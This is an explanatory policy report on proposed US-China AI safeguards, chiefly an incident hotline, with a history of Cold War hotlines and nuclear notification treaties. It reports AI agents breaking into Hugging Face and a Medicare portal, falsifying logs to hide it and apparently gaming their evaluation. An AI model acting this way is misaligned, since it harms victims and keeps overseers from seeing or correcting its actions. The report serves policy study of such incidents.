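# Proposed AI guardrails among major powers: incident hotlines, joint safety labs, weapons red lines, compute monitoring and limits on self-improvement

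## The proposed measures and the talks behind them

AI guardrails among major powers are proposed measures to keep advanced AI from causing a disaster or a war between rival states. Most of the proposals concern the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The proposals address four dangers. An AI system may cause harm by accident. A third party, such as a criminal gang, may use one to break into a power grid or help make a biological weapon. One state may mistake an accident or a crime for an attack by the other. Finally, people may lose control of a system, meaning they can no longer direct, correct or stop it.

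An incident channel, which newspapers also call a hotline or red phone, is a standing line between governments for warning of serious AI incidents. It addresses the risk that one government will mistake such an incident for a deliberate attack by the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A call would not stop the agents, but it might give the other government a reason to wait before retaliating.

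In joint safety research, scientists from both countries would study how to make AI systems reliable and controllable, either in a shared laboratory or by exchanging results. This work addresses accidents and loss of control, whose technical causes neither country has fully solved. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for regular exchanges of research, including on ways to keep a model inside a safe environment. A Chinese scholar, whose views are summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, suggests that the two countries also rehearse AI emergencies, jointly or in parallel.

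Shared testing would let the sides compare their model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's account of such tests. The main worry here is misuse by third parties. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that small groups, or even individuals, could gain biological capabilities that once belonged to advanced state laboratories. The timing of tests matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter, because developers cannot withdraw them after release. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open-weight.

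Monitoring computing power means counting the specialised chips in a country's data centres or measuring the training runs that use them. It helps countries check whether a rival is keeping another promise, such as not training a model above a certain size, so it mainly addresses the risk of losing control of AI. It does not prevent accidents or stop criminals by itself.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict or ban weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A narrower promise would keep a person in charge of nuclear launch, or of any major military operation. Both address accidents and misread attacks, such as a machine mistaking a radar echo for a missile and starting a war before anyone has checked the screen.

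In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do it faster. States might limit how much of this research runs without people, or agree on a point at which developers must pause. The danger is that people lose control of AI systems, since they would struggle to correct a system if they did not understand how it was developed.

### Terms

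A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that the parties agree must never occur, whatever the benefit. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or a data exchange, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting either side's forces. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, instead of relying on the other's word.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. AI systems sometimes follow an instruction but miss its aim, like a teenager who clears the bedroom floor by pushing everything under the bed. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and it can be measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips.

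A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so it loses that status as more capable models appear. Governments have not yet agreed on a definition. Ahead of the September 2026 talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the United States and China to try to agree on basics "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

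### The talks from 2023 to 2026

The diplomacy began in early November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among those that signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. Two weeks later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California, and their governments moved towards formal bilateral talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results since then as "modest".

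The first official meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the conversation shifted to politics and trade. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator as supporting participants, so the problem may have had more to do with who led than with who attended.

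In Lima that November, Biden and Xi each declared that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's. Each government already thought the policy wise, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. This is parallel action, in which each country adopts a safety measure for its own reasons and tells the other what it is doing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the 2026 talks, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American administration. More than two years passed without another official AI dialogue, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*,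 calls remarkable given the pace of the technology.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company said it would not release the model publicly. It helped selected organisations, none of them Chinese, defend their systems.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun commented on the plan on 19 May, and *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef,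 soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. At this stage the dialogue rested on a Chinese announcement and an American official's remarks.

It first met in September, during trade talks in New York between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva.

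On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted to begin with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify commitments, then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. On the morning of 24 September, with Xi in Washington, Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

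The summit nonetheless produced the first written commitments of the Trump period. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's version. Its seventh point includes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), gives the American version, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the matching passage.

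The two versions agree in substance but differ slightly in wording. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI since that month, while the Chinese government kept "AI". Beijing scheduled the next exchange "in November 2026" and Washington "by November 2026". Neither government defined an incident in its passage. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum is not specific to AI, though officers may well be the first to face a misread AI incident.

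Asked on 28 September whether the U.S.-China talks could serve as a framework for the world, Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg notes.

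The agenda for the November round became clearer in October. 玉渊谭天, an account with links to Chinese state television, published a commentary titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). It cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to take up specifics in November. The commentary lists three subjects: a common way to grade risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and the inclusion of more countries in the discussion. Bessent described a partly different agenda on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

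Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy among several areas for more cooperation.

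The larger claims came a day later, and only in spoken remarks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, timing or application. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military action, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

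The promised November round was scheduled separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, though the Korea Times had guessed in September that the "next exchange" meant that meeting. A Taiwanese report from 21 November, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says officials were preparing a separate session for 27 November within the trade-consultation mechanism. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from 24 November, still describes the next dialogue as set for that month. The exact date comes from the udn report alone, and the sources up to 24 November do not show that the round took place.

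Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists only trade issues for that meeting, namely tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of a tariff truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The summit would be an obvious place to work out what the "joint guardrails" involve, though Trump did not promise that this would happen there.

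### Where each measure stands

The table shows where the proposals stood in late November 2026. "Agreed in writing" includes declarations that fall short of a formal agreement. "Announced orally" means a leader or official has reported an agreement but no text has been published. "Outsiders" are people with no part in the official talks, such as scholars, commentators and company heads.

| Measure | Status | Basis |
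|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Agreed in writing | Both governments' September texts, in Xinhua and The Korea Times |
| Incident channel | Agreed in writing, without a definition of an incident | The same two texts |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication, not specific to AI | Agreed in writing that the militaries will conclude one | Xinhua |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed in writing in 2024, as a declaration | MacCarthy and Schonander deny that it was a formal agreement |
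| Human involvement in major military action | Announced orally | Bessent on 20 November, in AsiaOne |
| "Joint guardrails" | Announced orally, content unknown | Trump on 20 November, in WGCU |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Proposed by officials | Bessent on 10 November, in The Straits Times |
| Treaty limits on autonomous weapons | Proposed by officials at the United Nations | The UN Secretary-General and many governments; no such item in the Chinese list of September outcomes |
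| Detailed rules on which incidents to report, and how fast | Proposed only by outsiders | 玉渊谭天, with its links to Chinese state television |
| Joint safety research and emergency exercises | Proposed only by outsiders | MacCarthy and Schonander on research; a scholar in aisafetychina on exercises |
| Ban on AI-made biological weapons, with verification | Proposed only by outsiders | Amodei at the Security Council, in Roytburg |
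| Monitoring of compute between states | Proposed only by outsiders | Researchers; no such item in the Chinese list of September outcomes |
| Limits on self-improving AI | Proposed only by outsiders | Researchers; Altman said only that OpenAI would slow its own development again, in Roytburg |

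## How an AI incident channel between governments would work

### What the two governments agreed

Each government's account of the Washington summit of 23 to 25 September 2026 covers the agreement to set up an incident channel in one sentence. China's foreign ministry wrote in its list of outcomes that the two countries "agree to establish" the channel. The White House's sentence, as quoted by The Korea Times, is nearly the same but uses a different tense and the term "SI". In both accounts, the two countries still had to set up the channel. The White House said they had "established" the wider dialogue, while Beijing said they had agreed to establish it.

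Trump uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt the term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. If anyone took the term literally, the channel could exclude incidents involving much weaker models, which can still shut down a hospital's computers. The difference in wording is probably harmless, but it would help to settle it before an emergency.

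On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which the two sides would alert each other to serious incidents, The Straits Times reports. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His description suggests that minor incidents would not go through the channel, but he did not explain what makes an incident serious.

Neither government has published a list of events that would trigger a message, named the office that would send or receive it, or set a deadline for replies. The agreement also doesn't require AI companies to tell their own government when something goes wrong. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". Officials were going to work out such details in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to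 discuss AI safety* (2026). But when Bessent described the results of that meeting on 20 November, he spoke about military decisions and chips. Neither Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* nor The Straits Times reports any terms for the channel.

### From discovery to follow-up

Most of the work behind a warning happens inside one country. A developer has to notice an incident and report it to its government. The government has to judge whether the incident is serious enough to tell a rival about, then send a message that the rival can authenticate. The rival has to answer, and both governments have to follow up once they know more. The channel can fail at any of these steps, even if the communication line works.

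An incident can be hard to notice because an agent that leaves its test environment may hide the fact. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA reports that the agents falsified logs to conceal their activity. Engineers use logs to reconstruct what a program did, so a developer whose logs have been falsified may first hear of the problem from the victim. If someone else is running an open-weight model, its developer has no logs to check.

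The victim of an attack may also struggle to investigate it, because safety restrictions that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping defenders. Hugging Face tried to use an American company's model in its defence but found that it had too many safety restrictions to be useful, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), so it turned to a Chinese model instead.

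Once a developer knows, it has to tell its government, but little law requires it to do so. Paul Triolo, the analyst who had hoped for a shared definition of a frontier model, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US federal framework for frontier models followed an executive order of 2 June 2026. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the framework as voluntary in name, secret, and in practice a licensing system. Before the September talks, American officials also floated the idea that labs in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The think tank considers this inadequate. Self-policing would also let each company decide what to tell its government,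 which is a weak basis for a warning system.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is firmer. It gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only when it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The state may pass reports on to federal officials but does not have to. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. An auditor might find an incident that a company had hidden, but probably far too late for a warning.

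China sets shorter reporting deadlines. Since November 2025, its internet regulator has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators to do so within four hours. But these rules mainly bind the victim of a break-in, so a developer whose agent had broken into somebody else's network could argue that it had nothing to report.

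In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China. They would open the channel anyway, because waiting for mature domestic systems may take too long while the risks grow. They also concede that a government that knows too little about what is happening at its own companies could confuse the other side. Their argument is reasonable as long as nobody treats a lack of reports as evidence that nothing has happened. Companies also have reasons to stay silent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in Khaleej Times that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

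### Where to set the threshold

If a report reaches the government, officials have to decide whether to tell the rival, and experts have suggested quite different thresholds for doing so. Triolo suggests a low one, where the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do real physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital.

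Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an AI system endangering life or property, through malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour, in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

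The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to open an "AI red phone" and, separately, to define a "genuine security threat". The second phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted to distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition. The definition would determine when the countries should slow AI development. Because that is a much larger step than making a call, the definition could sensibly be narrower than the threshold for using the phone.

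A high reporting threshold keeps minor incidents off the channel, but it requires officials to know how serious an incident is before they report it, and they usually won't know that in the first hours. A low threshold lets them report early, but an important warning could get lost among dozens of trivial ones. The obvious compromise is to let technical staff exchange minor reports and to reserve calls to senior officials for incidents that are causing, or could soon cause, serious harm. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers with different procedures, drawing on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

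### Sending the message and getting an answer

The government receiving a warning must recognise the sender. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the talks, but a finance minister's office is not an obvious place to send an urgent technical alert, especially outside office hours. Triolo expects the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

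Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. China's foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh would also consider letting the regulator lead, so that messages reach technical experts at once. They prefer civilian offices because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen.

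Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a larger structure around the hotline. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. They would agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely and review incidents afterwards. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, including encounters between uncrewed vehicles. This design would involve more of the people who would know what had happened in an incident, but it would also require more meetings that a political dispute could disrupt.

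The office that runs the channel should be able to last through changes of administration. Asia Society notes that the State Department envoy who helped lead the 2024 Geneva talks held a post that was gone after the next one. China's foreign ministry led its side with support from several other agencies, according to Geopolitechs, so Beijing would have to decide who could speak for all of them.

Messages have to be authentic, because a forged warning could start the panic the channel is meant to prevent, and a forged all-clear could leave an attack running. Recognizing an official's voice on the phone isn't enough, since software can now imitate it. The two offices would need to exchange cryptographic keys beforehand, so that a computer could check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. They would also need a second way to confirm each message. Elmgren and Koh recommend a standard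 template for notifications, which would spare translators and engineers from arguing over terms during an incident.

The receiving government then has to answer. Elmgren and Koh point out that the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow for software that can attack thousands of computers in an afternoon. Chinese officials have also left earlier American calls unanswered during crises. An AI channel could require an immediate acknowledgement and a fuller reply within a fixed number of hours. To acknowledge a message, the receiving government would only have to confirm that a responsible person had read it and was checking it, not accept the sender's account.

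The follow-up matters because the first account will often be partly wrong. The sender may have undercounted the machines involved or named the wrong model, and the recipient needs to know that corrections are normal. Godek and Elmgren therefore include consultation and review after each incident. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges even when nothing is wrong, so that the staff at both ends know each other and the procedures. The Center for American Progress suggested a useful first exercise, in which American officials would brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions.

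### If Hugging Face had been a Chinese state system

The dates of that break-in show how the chain might perform. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face discovered the intrusion "early last week" (apparently about 13 July) without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

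The right-hand column of this table describes a hypothetical case in which the agents broke into a Chinese ministry's servers on the same dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The agents are inside a Chinese state network |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face discovers the break-in but not its source | Beijing knows of an attack, and Washington knows nothing |
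| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The ministry has no reason to publish, and Beijing must decide whether to ask Washington |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers | Washington could send its first accurate explanation, if OpenAI tells it |
| 4 August | Fifteen days have passed since OpenAI's discovery | A report to California falls due, if the incident qualifies |
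| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Beijing can examine detailed evidence |

For the first week, the US government would have had no alert to send, because OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators would have been looking at hundreds of programs that worked together and hid the traces of their activity. So a channel that carried only warnings would have been useless when suspicion was greatest.

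A channel that also let governments ask questions might have helped. On 13 or 14 July, Beijing could have asked whether Washington knew of any AI system that had escaped or was running a hacking exercise. CAISI could then have asked the few American companies with agents this capable. OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation at the time, so an urgent call from the US government would have given it reason to check. That could have saved several days, but only if Beijing was willing to admit the breach and CAISI had somebody on duty to make the calls.

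On 20 July domestic reporting becomes the weak point. Nobody had died, so California's clause on loss of control would not apply. The agents' false logs might bring the incident under the clause on deception, but that clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether this was such a test. Even if the incident qualified, OpenAI could lawfully have waited until 4 August, 24 days after the attack began, before telling a state office.

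If OpenAI had called Washington at once, American officials would still have had to decide whether to notify Beijing. Under Triolo's trigger they should, since agents had entered a Chinese system without permission. Under Chan's they might wait to see whether the intrusion had caused serious damage. Waiting would be a mistake here, because the danger comes from what the Chinese government may believe about the intrusion, and a break-in that damages nothing can look like preparation for a later attack.

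A good first message would identify the company and the approximate start of the attack, then say whether OpenAI had stopped the agents and how Chinese engineers could find any remaining access. Beijing would acknowledge the message and compare the details with its own records, but it might still wait for evidence. In the real case, the public investigations appeared 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, and a government that suspects an attack is unlikely to wait that long before acting. The two governments would therefore need to exchange evidence privately well before publication.

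### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also broke into a health data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice only after a delay. Australia is a close American ally, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the delay. A hotline between governments can't speed up a warning that the company hasn't yet given to any government.

The case also shows how the proposed thresholds differ. Triolo's trigger would clearly cover a similar breach in China. Chan's would cover it only if the harm were serious. Elmgren and Koh's definition probably would not cover it, because copying health records need not endanger lives or require a large-scale emergency response. Yet a government would want to know at once that a foreign company's agent had accessed its citizens' medical data. This supports a low threshold for technical notices, at least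 when the victim is a state body.

Elmgren and Koh favour a bilateral channel between the United States and China because the two countries lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. Those are sound reasons to start with two countries, but AI agents can cross any country's borders, and a bilateral channel would not directly help a third country such as Australia. The global alert system that Amodei proposed at the Security Council would include other countries, but many more governments would have to agree to it.

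### Accident, attack or alibi

The channel would be most useful when a government cannot tell an escaped AI system from a state attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy warns that because major powers mistrust each other, they could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, said of the Hugging Face case, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." A third party could also cause this confusion. Nonzero describes a hypothetical case in which a non-state group uses an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid, and influential opponents of China in Washington are among the first to react.

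Elmgren and Koh want to ban attribution on the line and send clearly adversarial attacks by states through other channels. This would keep engineers from trading accusations. But the cause of an incident is often unknown for the first few days, so the channel has to accept incidents before their cause is clear. The ban also needs an exception to let a government admit responsibility. If an American company's agents have broken into a Chinese network, the most useful thing Washington could say is that the agents were American.

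Some evidence can help separate an accident from an attack. A developer can show when it started a test, what instructions it gave the agents and when it noticed the escape. The agents' behaviour may also help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation would score them, which would be of little use to a spy agency. The developer could also announce exactly when it would shut the agents down, so that the victim could check whether the intrusion stopped at that time. If it did, the victim would know that the source had been found, but not that the break-in was accidental.

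A government that had launched an attack could tell much the same story, blaming a runaway agent and supplying convincing logs, which are easy to edit. "The AI did it" would then become a standard alibi, and honest warnings would lose their value. The Chinese technology company Tencent has already given an unproven explanation of this kind. In October 2026 investigators reported that agents linked to Tencent were seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times. The explanation may well be true, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

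The two governments could discourage false claims of accident by agreeing that an accident does not cancel responsibility. The country the agents came from would still have to stop them, help repair the damage and let the victim's experts question the developer. A warning sent before the victim noticed anything would be more credible than one sent after it complained. A government that routinely disclosed minor accidents, even embarrassing ones, would also be more credible when it reported a large one. A careful liar could still go undetected, but even a doubtful claim of accident can be useful in a crisis if it gives the victim a reason to demand repairs instead of retaliating.

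### What an alert gives away

An alert can reveal that a company has a model, perhaps unannounced, that can break into a certain kind of system. It may also describe the software flaw that the agents used, which the recipient could exploit against others before they fix it. A government that asks for help, as Beijing would have to in the Hugging Face example, reveals that its defences failed and how quickly it noticed.

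Trump told reporters after the September summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about sharing American AI progress in general, but an official who had to approve an alert would probably remember the remark. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, and that how long it lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

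Elmgren and Koh's limit to factual, technical information is a sensible start. In the first message, the sender could leave out the model's design, training methods and full range of abilities, but should state which systems the agents have reached, whether they are still active and how the recipient can block them. Deciding when to disclose the software flaw is harder, because defenders may need the details to protect themselves. If the intrusion has stopped, the sender could wait until the software's maker has a fix. If the agents are still moving through a hospital network, the sender should share the details at once and accept the risk.

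## What earlier hotlines and notification agreements achieved

No government has used an AI incident channel in a crisis, but rival powers have had hotlines and accident-notification agreements since 1963. The hotlines between Washington and Moscow have a fairly good record, but those between Washington and Beijing have a poor one, which matters for the AI channel that the US and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

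### The Moscow-Washington line

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exchanged letters through their embassies. A messenger brought one of Khrushchev's letters to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October 1962, or 9:43 a.m. in Washington, according to the embassy's cover note in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Translating, transmitting and delivering the letter took more than eleven hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. Kennedy's advisers spent that whole day debating without the letter, which appeared to confirm a possible settlement.

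*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to 1958, when the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested one to American officials. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed why both leaders needed it. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

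The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was a teletype link, which printed typed messages. Its designers avoided voice calls because they feared hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), a copy of which is kept by the Federation of American Scientists, each government wrote in its own language and gave the other four sets of teleprinters, so that both could print the foreign alphabet. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Both governments had to keep the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to their leaders. The agreement's only condition for using the link was a "time of emergency", which it did not define.

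Washington used the line in November 1963 to tell Moscow officially of Kennedy's assassination, as eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* recounts. The first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war. In it, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, urged President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence with Israel. The message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Johnson answered at 8:57, according to the archive entry for Kosygin's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967). The two leaders exchanged 19 messages in six days.

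The exchange of 8 June came closest to the hotline's intended use. Israeli forces had attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty, and Johnson wrote to Kosygin, partly to explain why American aircraft were heading there. Simon and Simon report that Kosygin first learned of the attack from this message, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The hotline also helped correct a false accusation. When the Soviet press claimed that American planes were fighting for Israel, Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which found no American involvement, and Soviet media stopped making the claim. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting the claim after Moscow had dropped it.

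The line worked less well for bargaining. On 6 June, Johnson's reply reached Moscow after the two countries' UN ambassadors had begun meeting in New York, so the American ambassador relayed its contents to his Soviet counterpart. The Soviet leadership took about ten hours to send a message it had already approved, and its instructions to New York lagged behind events. On 10 June, Kosygin used the line to threaten action "including military" if Israel did not stop. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and Johnson made no counter-threat. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mostly to level-headed decisions in Washington.

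The line also went unused from 12 May to 4 June, although the crisis was building and either leader could have used it. Still, both governments kept it, modernised it several times and used it in ten more known episodes during the Cold War.

### Rules for warships

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at sea, sometimes passing close enough to collide. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for captains. For example, they could not simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships, and they had to give advance notice of exercises that endangered shipping. Complaints went through the naval attachés at the two embassies, and the navies met every year to review incidents.

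Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from one hundred to forty a year within two years. Relations were improving generally at the time, so the agreement can't be credited with the whole drop. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. David Winkler's history of these encounters lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including some with the Chinese navy, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. That is far fewer than forty a year would produce, so the two counts probably use different definitions.

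The annual INCSEA meeting has proved durable. The US and Russian navies met in Moscow in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to US European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in May 2021, according to the US Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Routine meetings between specialists may last longer than more prominent ones because politicians have little to gain by attending or cancelling them.

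### Notification after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Swedish officials started asking where it came from. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October.

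The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. Under Article 2, the state can do this directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Article 5 lists what it must report, including the time, exact place, presumed cause and weather. Article 7 requires each state to name a contact point and the IAEA to keep its own open at all hours. The convention is the earlier agreement that most resembles what an AI channel would need, because it deals with accidents that start inside one country and hurt another. However, Article 3 leaves a large gap by letting each state choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

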